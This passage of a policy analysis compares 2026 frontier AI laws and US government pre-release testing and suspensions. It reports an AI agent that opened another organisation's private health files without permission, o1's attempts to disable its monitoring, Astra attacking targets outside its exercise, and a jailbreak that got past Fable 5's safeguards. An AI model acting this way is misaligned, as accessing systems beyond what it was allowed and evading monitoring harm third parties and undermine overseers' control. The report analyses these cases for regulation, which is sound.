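| **Who has duties** | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ training operations) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with most duties only for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | As in California |
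| **What the public sees** | A summary of the training data | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted annual audit |
| **What only authorities see** | Technical documentation and incident reports | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks of internal use | As in California | As in California |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | "Without undue delay", which a code of practice interprets as 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | As in New York |
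| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | As in New York |
| **Start** | Duties on 2 August 2025, fines on 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |

Under the Illinois act, incident reporting appears to begin when the act takes effect in January 2027, because the act's 2028 start date applies only to the framework and the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead lists incident reports among the duties that begin in 2028.

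Few models are large enough for the American laws to cover. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A developer has to comply if people in a state with such a law can use its models, wherever it has its headquarters. In principle that includes Chinese companies, though a state attorney general would find it hard to collect a fine from a company in China.

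A company that trains such a model but earns less than $500 million must still publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents. But in all three states, the fines in the table for breaking these duties apply only to large developers.

### The European rules

The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that leading developers disclosed little about how they built their models. Of the four laws, only the AI Act directly requires them to disclose this. A developer must document how it trained and tested a model, and give that documentation to the EU AI Office on request. It must also give businesses that build products on the model separate documents explaining what the model can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training data.

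The Act states these duties in general terms. In July 2025 the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts, which explains how a company can fulfil them. It has three chapters:

- The chapter on transparency contains a standard form on which the developer enters facts such as the model's size, its training compute and where its data came from. The form marks which entries are for the AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for business customers.
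- The chapter on copyright covers matters such as respecting websites' instructions not to collect their text.
- The chapter on safety and security applies only to models that pose systemic risk. A company that signs it writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model's risks before releasing the model.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta therefore does not have to follow the Code's detailed procedures, but it must still show that it fulfils its duties under the Act in some other way. The Commission has warned that companies that do not sign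 may receive more requests for information.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can send a developer a request that states what information it wants, why, and by when. The developer must answer, and the Commission can fine it for refusing or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. If the information is insufficient, the Commission can examine the model itself. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk or, as a last resort, to withdraw the model from the European market. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

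The AI Office can ask OpenAI, for example, which "diverse datasets" it used to train GPT-6 Astra. The public would not see the answer, because officials have to protect trade secrets, but at least someone outside the company would know it.

The size of Europe's fines also gives companies a reason to take the questions seriously. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but at most $1 million, or about ten minutes of revenue, for a single violation in California.

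### Holding a company to its own framework

A company that broke the promises it made at the Seoul summit faced embarrassment at worst. California's law attaches a penalty to a similar promise:

1. A large developer publishes a safety framework on ten topics, including which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it reviews its safeguards before a release, and how it uses outside assessors.
2. With each new frontier model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part. It can put this in a system card.
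3. If it makes a material change to the framework, it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
4. If it does not follow the framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, the state attorney general can sue.

Suppose a company's framework says that an outside laboratory will test every model for biological risks before release, and the company skips the test. Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission would have to show that the company had misled its customers about something they cared about. Under California law, failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

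But if the framework says only that the company "may consult external experts", skipping the test is not a violation. The law requires companies to address all ten topics, but they can do so vaguely. A company could also publish a modest framework to satisfy the law and put its more ambitious promises in a separate policy, which the state could not enforce in this way.

The California and New York frameworks cover the same ten topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical, but the wording differs. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. That difference may give New York's attorney general a slightly better case against a framework that mostly states good intentions.

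These laws also don't prevent a company from weakening its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. If a framework under SB 53 contained a similar pledge, the company could remove it as long as it explained why within a month. This is still better than a quiet deletion, because legislators and journalists would have a dated explanation to challenge.

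Enforcement also depends on an attorney general finding out that a company has broken its commitments. California and Illinois protect employees who work on serious risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company, and must share those reports with directors every quarter. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

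Illinois will add a more systematic check from 2028, when large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to examine whether they have complied with the rules on frameworks, reports and internal use. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of what the company has published, and the company cannot make the fee depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. This is a large improvement on the White House accord, under which an auditor's findings can stay inside the company. But an Illinois audit mostly checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company could pass by setting itself easy rules and following them.

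All three states let companies redact their published disclosures to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the original for five years. Anthropic's August Risk Report left out one incident completely, and an explanation of this kind would have helped its readers.

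Outsiders will have trouble judging how well SB 53 works. Lawsuits by the attorney general are public, but the incident reports that might lead to them are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may have to leave out many details to keep them anonymous. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

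### Models that only the company uses

A company's staff may use its most capable model to write code and run experiments for months before customers can use it. During that time, the model could do harm, for instance by sabotaging research or escaping the company's controls. The American laws require a public report only when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to third parties, so they deal with internal use separately.

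In California, a company's framework must explain how the company assesses the risk that a model it uses internally will cause a catastrophe, including by getting around human oversight. Every three months, the company sends a summary of its assessments to the Office of Emergency Services through a confidential channel. The office may show these summaries only to staff who need to know about them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

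A company that used a new model in-house for six months would normally send the state two summaries, and the public might learn nothing until its release. Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that it had an unreleased system more capable than Mythos 5, but SB 53 does not require companies to announce that such systems exist.

California's reporting duty has some gaps. A developer can choose a different "reasonable" schedule by informing the state in writing, whereas New York and Illinois have to agree to the change. California also receives the company's own summaries without the underlying test results. The state's Office of Emergency Services is known mainly for handling disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, rather than for evaluating AI. New York is setting up a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, and large developers will pay for it.

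The boundary of internal use is also unclear. None of the three laws counts giving outsiders a model as deployment if the main purpose is for them to help develop or evaluate it. That was arguably why 50,000 contractors could use Anthropic's models without biological filters, so a public report on deployment need not have covered their access. But the statutes do not define "internal", and the word seems odd for a model that 50,000 outsiders can use.

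In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, which may be before training has finished. Officials can therefore learn of a large model before its release, but the notice gives them little information about how the company uses it internally.

### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files. The case is a useful test of the incident rules because most people would probably expect a company to report it.

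California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. It has to be one of four things:

- **Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.** The files belonged to Medicare and had nothing to do with OpenAI's weights.
- **A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.** The laws define a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that breaks into a computer system without human supervision may be doing the right kind of thing to qualify, but opening some files does not cause harm on that scale.
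- **A company loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.** OpenAI may well have lost control of the agent, but there is no indication that anyone was hurt.
- **A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.** Deceiving the Medicare portal would not count. Hiding its activity from OpenAI might, but OpenAI's delay in noticing doesn't prove that the agent hid anything.

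The American definitions probably do not cover the incident. They would have covered it if the agent had deleted a record of a patient's allergy and the patient had died. The last category also excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, so a developer does not have to report results like o1's attempts to disable its monitoring.

The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" does not fit well either. It includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. EU law protects the privacy of medical records, but probably not those of Australians on an Australian website. The definition was written for finished AI systems, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that applying it literally to general-purpose models could defeat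 the purpose of the reporting duty.

The Code of Practice is more helpful because it sets deadlines for reporting several kinds of incident, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks. OpenAI signed the Code, and an agent that opens private files on a health portal has plausibly caused such a breach. OpenAI could reply that the breach was not serious. If the agent was running on an unreleased model, OpenAI could also point out that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

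Every deadline runs from about the date OpenAI learned of the incident. This table gives the deadlines if OpenAI learned of it on August 1 or August 31, as if New York's and Illinois's laws had already been in force.

| Rule | Would it cover the incident? | Deadline if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Deadline if OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly | 6 August | 5 September |
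| California | Probably not | 16 August | 15 September |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not | 4 August | 3 September |

A report on 10 September would have met only California's deadline, and only if OpenAI learned of the incident on or after 26 August. The report would have gone to officials in Brussels or the relevant state. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the organisation whose files its agent has opened.

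The delay before August would not have broken any of these deadlines. OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice what its agent had done, and a company that never noticed would never have to report. The American frameworks must describe how a company identifies critical incidents, but each company sets its own standard. Because the 72 hours start only when a company notices an incident, one that rarely checks its logs could still meet the deadline.

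Legislators had a reason to define incidents narrowly. If OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra as often in real use as in the simulated coding tasks (0.063% of turns), a million turns a day would produce about 630 daily reports, and the officials reading them would soon stop paying attention. But a rule could cover more than injuries without requiring a report every time an agent misbehaves. For example, it could require a report whenever an agent enters another organisation's private systems without permission. That would cover the Medicare incident but not an agent that deletes a file on its own user's computer.

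### What companies ask Congress for

*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants a law requiring prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. OpenAI published the proposal on 9 September, the day before it told the Australian government about the Medicare files.

It also calls for common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules on incident reports, and compulsory monitoring for models that act against their developers' intentions. Developers would not be able to deploy a model until it passed an alignment evaluation. Most of these measures would go beyond the state laws, which require a company to say what tests it ran but not to run any particular test or get a particular result.

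OpenAI also backed four California bills, on subjects including independent evaluation and standards for auditors. The governor had signed two of them by the time OpenAI published its proposal. OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states create a common standard in practice and Congress later writes it into national law. Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. She also notes that OpenAI had already pushed to toughen a California law it originally opposed.

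On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a national law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains what they would mean in practice:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks when they train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's.
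4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones.
5. The authorities could block a company from training or deploying a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards.

The first principle would fill the largest gap in the state laws. At present, a company summarises its internal risks for officials after the fact, and the public sees an assessment only when the model is released. OpenAI's proposed evaluation comes before deployment, so it would not by itself stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Compulsory monitoring might help if it covered internal use.

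The fourth and fifth principles would let officials act on bad news, which disclosure alone cannot do. Regulators could also extend the waiting period, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. A short trial is a sensible way to learn the drawbacks of a delay, but 14 days leaves much less time to discover a problem than the 60 days Amodei wants the law to require.

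Anthropic had proposed parts of this earlier. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that officials need the power to prevent or discourage the release of any model at serious risk of causing a catastrophe. In a more detailed framework from June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for specific catastrophic risks, publish what they find, and answer to an agency that can act on the results. The rules would apply to models capable of causing a catastrophe, and would use revenue and spending thresholds to identify very large developers. This proposal is hard to reconcile with David Sacks's claim that Anthropic wants a low compute threshold that would burden start-ups, though a company can lobby for something different from what it publishes.

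Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thinks Anthropic has done that. Common Dreams reports his claim that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted was a draft the industry wrote in October. The draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's essay. To give the company a simple way to prove him wrong, he suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

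Other critics think the proposal would fail even if Congress passed it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose, so approving models one at a time would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for the second and fifth principles, but less so for the fourth, because its waiting period of 60 to 90 days applies regardless of the test results. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers that period too short.

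### The administration's objections

InfoCom reports that President Trump has argued that strict rules would slow American progress and that China could catch up. This is a reasonable objection to waiting periods and limits on training, which delay American companies by design, but a much weaker one to disclosure. Writing a report on a finished model takes some staff time but barely delays the next model. Chinese developers could learn something from published reports, which is one reason the state laws allow redactions for national security.

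Amodei answers the objection by proposing to slow China down as well. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and do more to stop the theft of model weights. If this worked, American companies would have more room to be careful. But it might not work, and a law that made American caution depend on China staying behind would be hard to defend if Chinese companies caught up anyway.

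The administration also objects to states making their own rules, because companies might have to comply with fifty different laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. New York passed the RAISE Act anyway, and Illinois later passed SB 315. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law was invalid.

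States have so far mostly copied one another's rules for frontier models. New York originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, then reduced them to about California's level and adopted California's definitions. The main remaining difference is the deadline for reporting incidents. A company can meet the deadline in all three states by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 when lives are in danger, although *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's version "another unique state standard". The three states also plan to let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead, if one exists that is at least as strict.

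A federal law may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, though Trump could veto it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Such a law could also reduce what developers have to disclose. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so if Congress required incident reports within 30 days and prohibited states from asking for more, the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines would no longer apply. Amodei wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they have followed the rules. The industry's October draft would have overridden some of the state laws.

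## What do governments see before a model is released?

In the United States and Britain, whose governments run the best-known testing bodies, officials usually see a model before its release only because the developer has agreed to show it. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois do not give officials a right to test models before release, although the European Commission can examine models sold in Europe. In June 2026 the American government suspended one release and restricted another, which made it less clear how voluntary the developers' cooperation was.

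### What the testers get

In the United States, CAISI signs an agreement with each developer. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that these agreements let the center evaluate models before and after public release. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen on classified systems. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

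Removing the safeguards lets testers distinguish what a model can do from what it will do for a customer. If a filtered model refuses a request to break into a network, the tester does not learn whether it could have succeeded. The tester can measure the ability without the filters, then restore them and try to get around them. A government needs both results because a thief who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

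Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 gives some idea of how much work pre-release testing can involve. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but it has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The statement does not say how many of those hours came from the governments. No tester found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to help with a wide range of forbidden tasks.

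That is encouraging, but a model's users can collectively spend much longer looking for jailbreaks than its testers can. Suppose that a universal jailbreak takes 5,000 hours of effort to find on average, and that every hour is equally likely to succeed. Testers who spend 1,000 hours have an 18% chance of finding it. If users spend 20,000 hours trying in the first month after release, they have a 98% chance.

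Officials tell the developer what they found, and it can then improve its safeguards and submit them for another test. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to expand this cooperation by giving officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assigning technical staff to help with the tests, and providing computing power for government research. The public learns much less. UK AISI publishes some of its results and developers quote others in system cards, but CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November.

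### How the agreements developed

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. Britain and the United States each created an institute to do the testing, but neither institute could require a company to provide a model.

MeriTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI reached agreements with the American institute in August 2024. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In 2025, Britain also signed broader memoranda of understanding, covering public services as well as safety, with Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December.

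On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) concludes that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, although Meta was not among the five.

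Tom's Hardware points out that CAISI has no permanent legal standing because Congress has not passed any of the proposals to give it one. Its leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as director after four days. White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, though he had given up shares in the company to take the post. Conflicts of interest are a reasonable concern in a regulator, but few people outside the leading companies have experience testing the leading models. An agency that rules out those companies' former employees will find it harder to recruit experts.

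### What the tests have found

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

Long attacks are hard because a single mistake can end them. If all 32 steps are equally difficult and the model must succeed at every one, completing 30% of attempts requires a success rate of about 96% per step. A model with a 90% success rate per step would complete only about 3% of attempts, while one with a 99% rate would complete 72%. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that rarely finishes an attack into one that usually does. This is a good reason to test each new model instead of relying on its predecessor's results.

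With only ten attempts, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the result would be a poor basis for ranking Mythos Preview against a similar model. It does show that the model could finish the simulated attack without improbable luck. A real network might be harder to attack, since its staff could notice the intruder.

The Information reported that Anthropic shared Mythos with selected partners that April but did not release it to the public. That decision is consistent with UK AISI's result, but Anthropic may well have made it based on its own tests.

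UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September. Later that month, UK AISI published a report on tests run with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off. The Next Web reported that Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was 12% in the exercises that its system card describes, so the rate probably depends heavily on how testers design the exercise.

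OpenAI went ahead with the release and described some of UK AISI's results in the system card. Clearer instructions had almost eliminated the attacks in UK AISI's tests, so businesses that use Astra can reduce the risk by stating explicitly which systems the model may enter. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI changed the model itself because of the tests.

### The executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The review works roughly as follows:

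1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides this with the help of a classified benchmark.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
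3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, so that operators of important infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences.
4. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The review can last at most 30 days, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that a company does not have to wait for officials to finish it. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

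The review covers only cybersecurity, so it would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus. CAISI also evaluates biological and chemical risks, but under its own agreements.

The order states that nothing in its section on the review authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for releasing a model. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines.

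*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the administration had finished the framework by 4 August. The administration did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

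### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

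The letter relied on export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Under American law, showing a controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the letter as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

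According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the national security concern, and officials initially gave the company only verbal evidence. The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all of which it considered less capable, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the technique gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models.

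Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government did not give its own evidence in the letter. Officials might also have feared that a technique that unlocked a harmless task would unlock a harmful one. Anthropic responds that many jailbreaks are narrow, and that this one unlocked only routine defensive work that its safeguards had blocked as a precaution.

The company nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according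 to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Its testers may have missed something important, or other officials may have been less willing to accept the same risk. If CAISI really thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, disagreement within the government is the more likely explanation. Testing a model before release does not prevent a sudden suspension if the testers' opinion is not binding.

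The suspension also caused problems for the government. NSA analysts who had been testing Mythos reportedly lost access to it during the dispute (Hashim, 2026, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*). Legion, a legal software start-up, sued the government over the loss of the models.

### The approved customers of GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks later, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

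OpenAI opened the preview to around 20 organisations on 26 June without naming them, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On the same day, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release.

Accounts of the government's role during those two weeks differ. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government about its partners' participation. But according to The Information, Sam Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that customers needed clearance, but also that OpenAI described a process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback.

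If an official objected to a customer, a company that only had to listen to feedback could still serve that customer, but one that needed approval could not. Altman's wording suggests that OpenAI needed approval in practice, even though it had agreed to the arrangement.

### Cooperation or licensing?

A licence is permission that someone needs before doing something. Normally a statute says who needs one, what an applicant has to show, and how to appeal against a refusal. The government's dealings with AI companies in 2026 resembled licensing to different degrees:

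| | Could the developer legally refuse? | Was there a published standard for release? | Who chose the users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Yes | No | The developer |
| The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | No | The Commerce Department excluded foreign nationals |
| The request about GPT-5.6 | Apparently | No | OpenAI proposed customers, and the government approved them or gave feedback |
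| The review under the executive order | Yes | No | The developer and the government choose the early partners together |

Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning its existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, the former Mercatus fellow who had since advised the Trump administration and become a critic of it, called the regime informal, with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Ball had just announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to Hashim's newsletter, so he was not a neutral observer. But the complaint does not depend on his motives. Without published criteria or an appeal, a rejected company cannot show that officials treated it unfairly, and the officials cannot easily prove otherwise.

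The administration defended the restrictions as a response to the models' abilities, not a new enthusiasm for regulation. Axios' source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it, which was sensible after the confusion over Fable 5.

OpenAI defended its decision as the best way to reach a wide release within weeks, but did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". It argued that limiting access kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. Anthropic was more critical of the government, although it supports the government having the power to block unsafe models. It wanted that power to come from a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It argued that the order against Fable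 5 met none of these conditions.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's agreement was voluntary. The government had just shut down the best models of its competitor Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. But Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's suspension. Both may have influenced the company, and the earlier order could have made the government's request more persuasive even without a threat.

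"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 between 12 June and 1 July, because Anthropic needed the government's permission to offer them to foreign nationals. It describes GPT-5.6's case less accurately, because OpenAI had apparently not received a legal order. Hashim thinks the country had acquired a de facto licensing system. He criticises the lack of standards but thinks it was good that the government acted at all. The intervention gave officials time to examine two unusually capable models, but if Anthropic's tests are right, in Fable 5's case they spent that time on a technique that posed little danger.

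The law helps explain why the government acted so bluntly. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SecureWorld (*Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*) that existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for forcing a company to submit a model. If so, the administration could stop foreigners from using a model but could not order the company to let officials test it first. A legislature designing the system from scratch would probably also give officials the power to require testing, which is less drastic.

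A developer that submits its model for voluntary review may also give officials a reason to impose compulsory restrictions on it. The executive order's clause ruling out licensing does not mention export controls, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026) argues that a model the government designates as a covered frontier model is a strong candidate for export controls. Congress could reduce this risk by specifying what officials may do with the results of a voluntary test.

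### The models Britain did not get

UK AISI's access to new American models depends on the consent of the companies and, as became clear in September 2026, of the American government. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the administration asked the two companies not to give UK AISI new models until American officials had reviewed them, and that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg.

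Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official who defended the request to Politico. The official said that the companies were American and that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. If a new model can find unknown flaws in government computers, officials have a reason to look for those flaws before more people can use it. But this justifies a short head start more than an indefinite delay.

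The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But UK AISI helped test Fable 5 before its June launch and Astra before its September launch. Either American officials had seen both models first, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

Anthropic did not give UK AISI its model Mythos 5.1, explaining that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic declined to submit a model twice within a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He argued that the institute's trusted relationships still let it test models that were jumps in capability across the industry, and gave Astra as an example.

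That defence is partly reasonable, since testing one leading model can reveal risks that similar models share. But it reveals much less about other companies' safeguards, because each company builds its own. Losing a second group of testers also makes it more likely that everyone will miss a flaw. If the American and British testers each have a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, and the chances are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one will find it.

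The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models. The British government had lost its access without any change to its own laws, and no law it passed could have guaranteed that access would continue.

### What the tests leave undecided

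Under the executive order, the 30 days come just before a developer shares a model with its partners. By then, the developer's own staff may have used the model for months. A developer can ask for a designation during development but does not have to, so the review might come too late to stop a dangerous model from doing harm inside the company. A test before release can also become outdated if the developer later changes the model or its safeguards. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 is a benign example, and CAISI tested it again.

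The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could publish the rules, such as which kinds of model it reviews, who decides and how a company can challenge the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's most consequential outputs entirely on "institutional faith", but at present the public has to take both the companies and the testers on faith.

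Relying on consent has advantages too. Companies provide models without safeguards, along with staff and computing power, and might share less with an agency that was looking for reasons to fine them. Chris Fall, Burns's successor as CAISI director, said the agreements helped the center expand its work at "a critical moment". A legal duty to submit models would not have to end this cooperation, and it would also give officials information about the companies least willing to cooperate.

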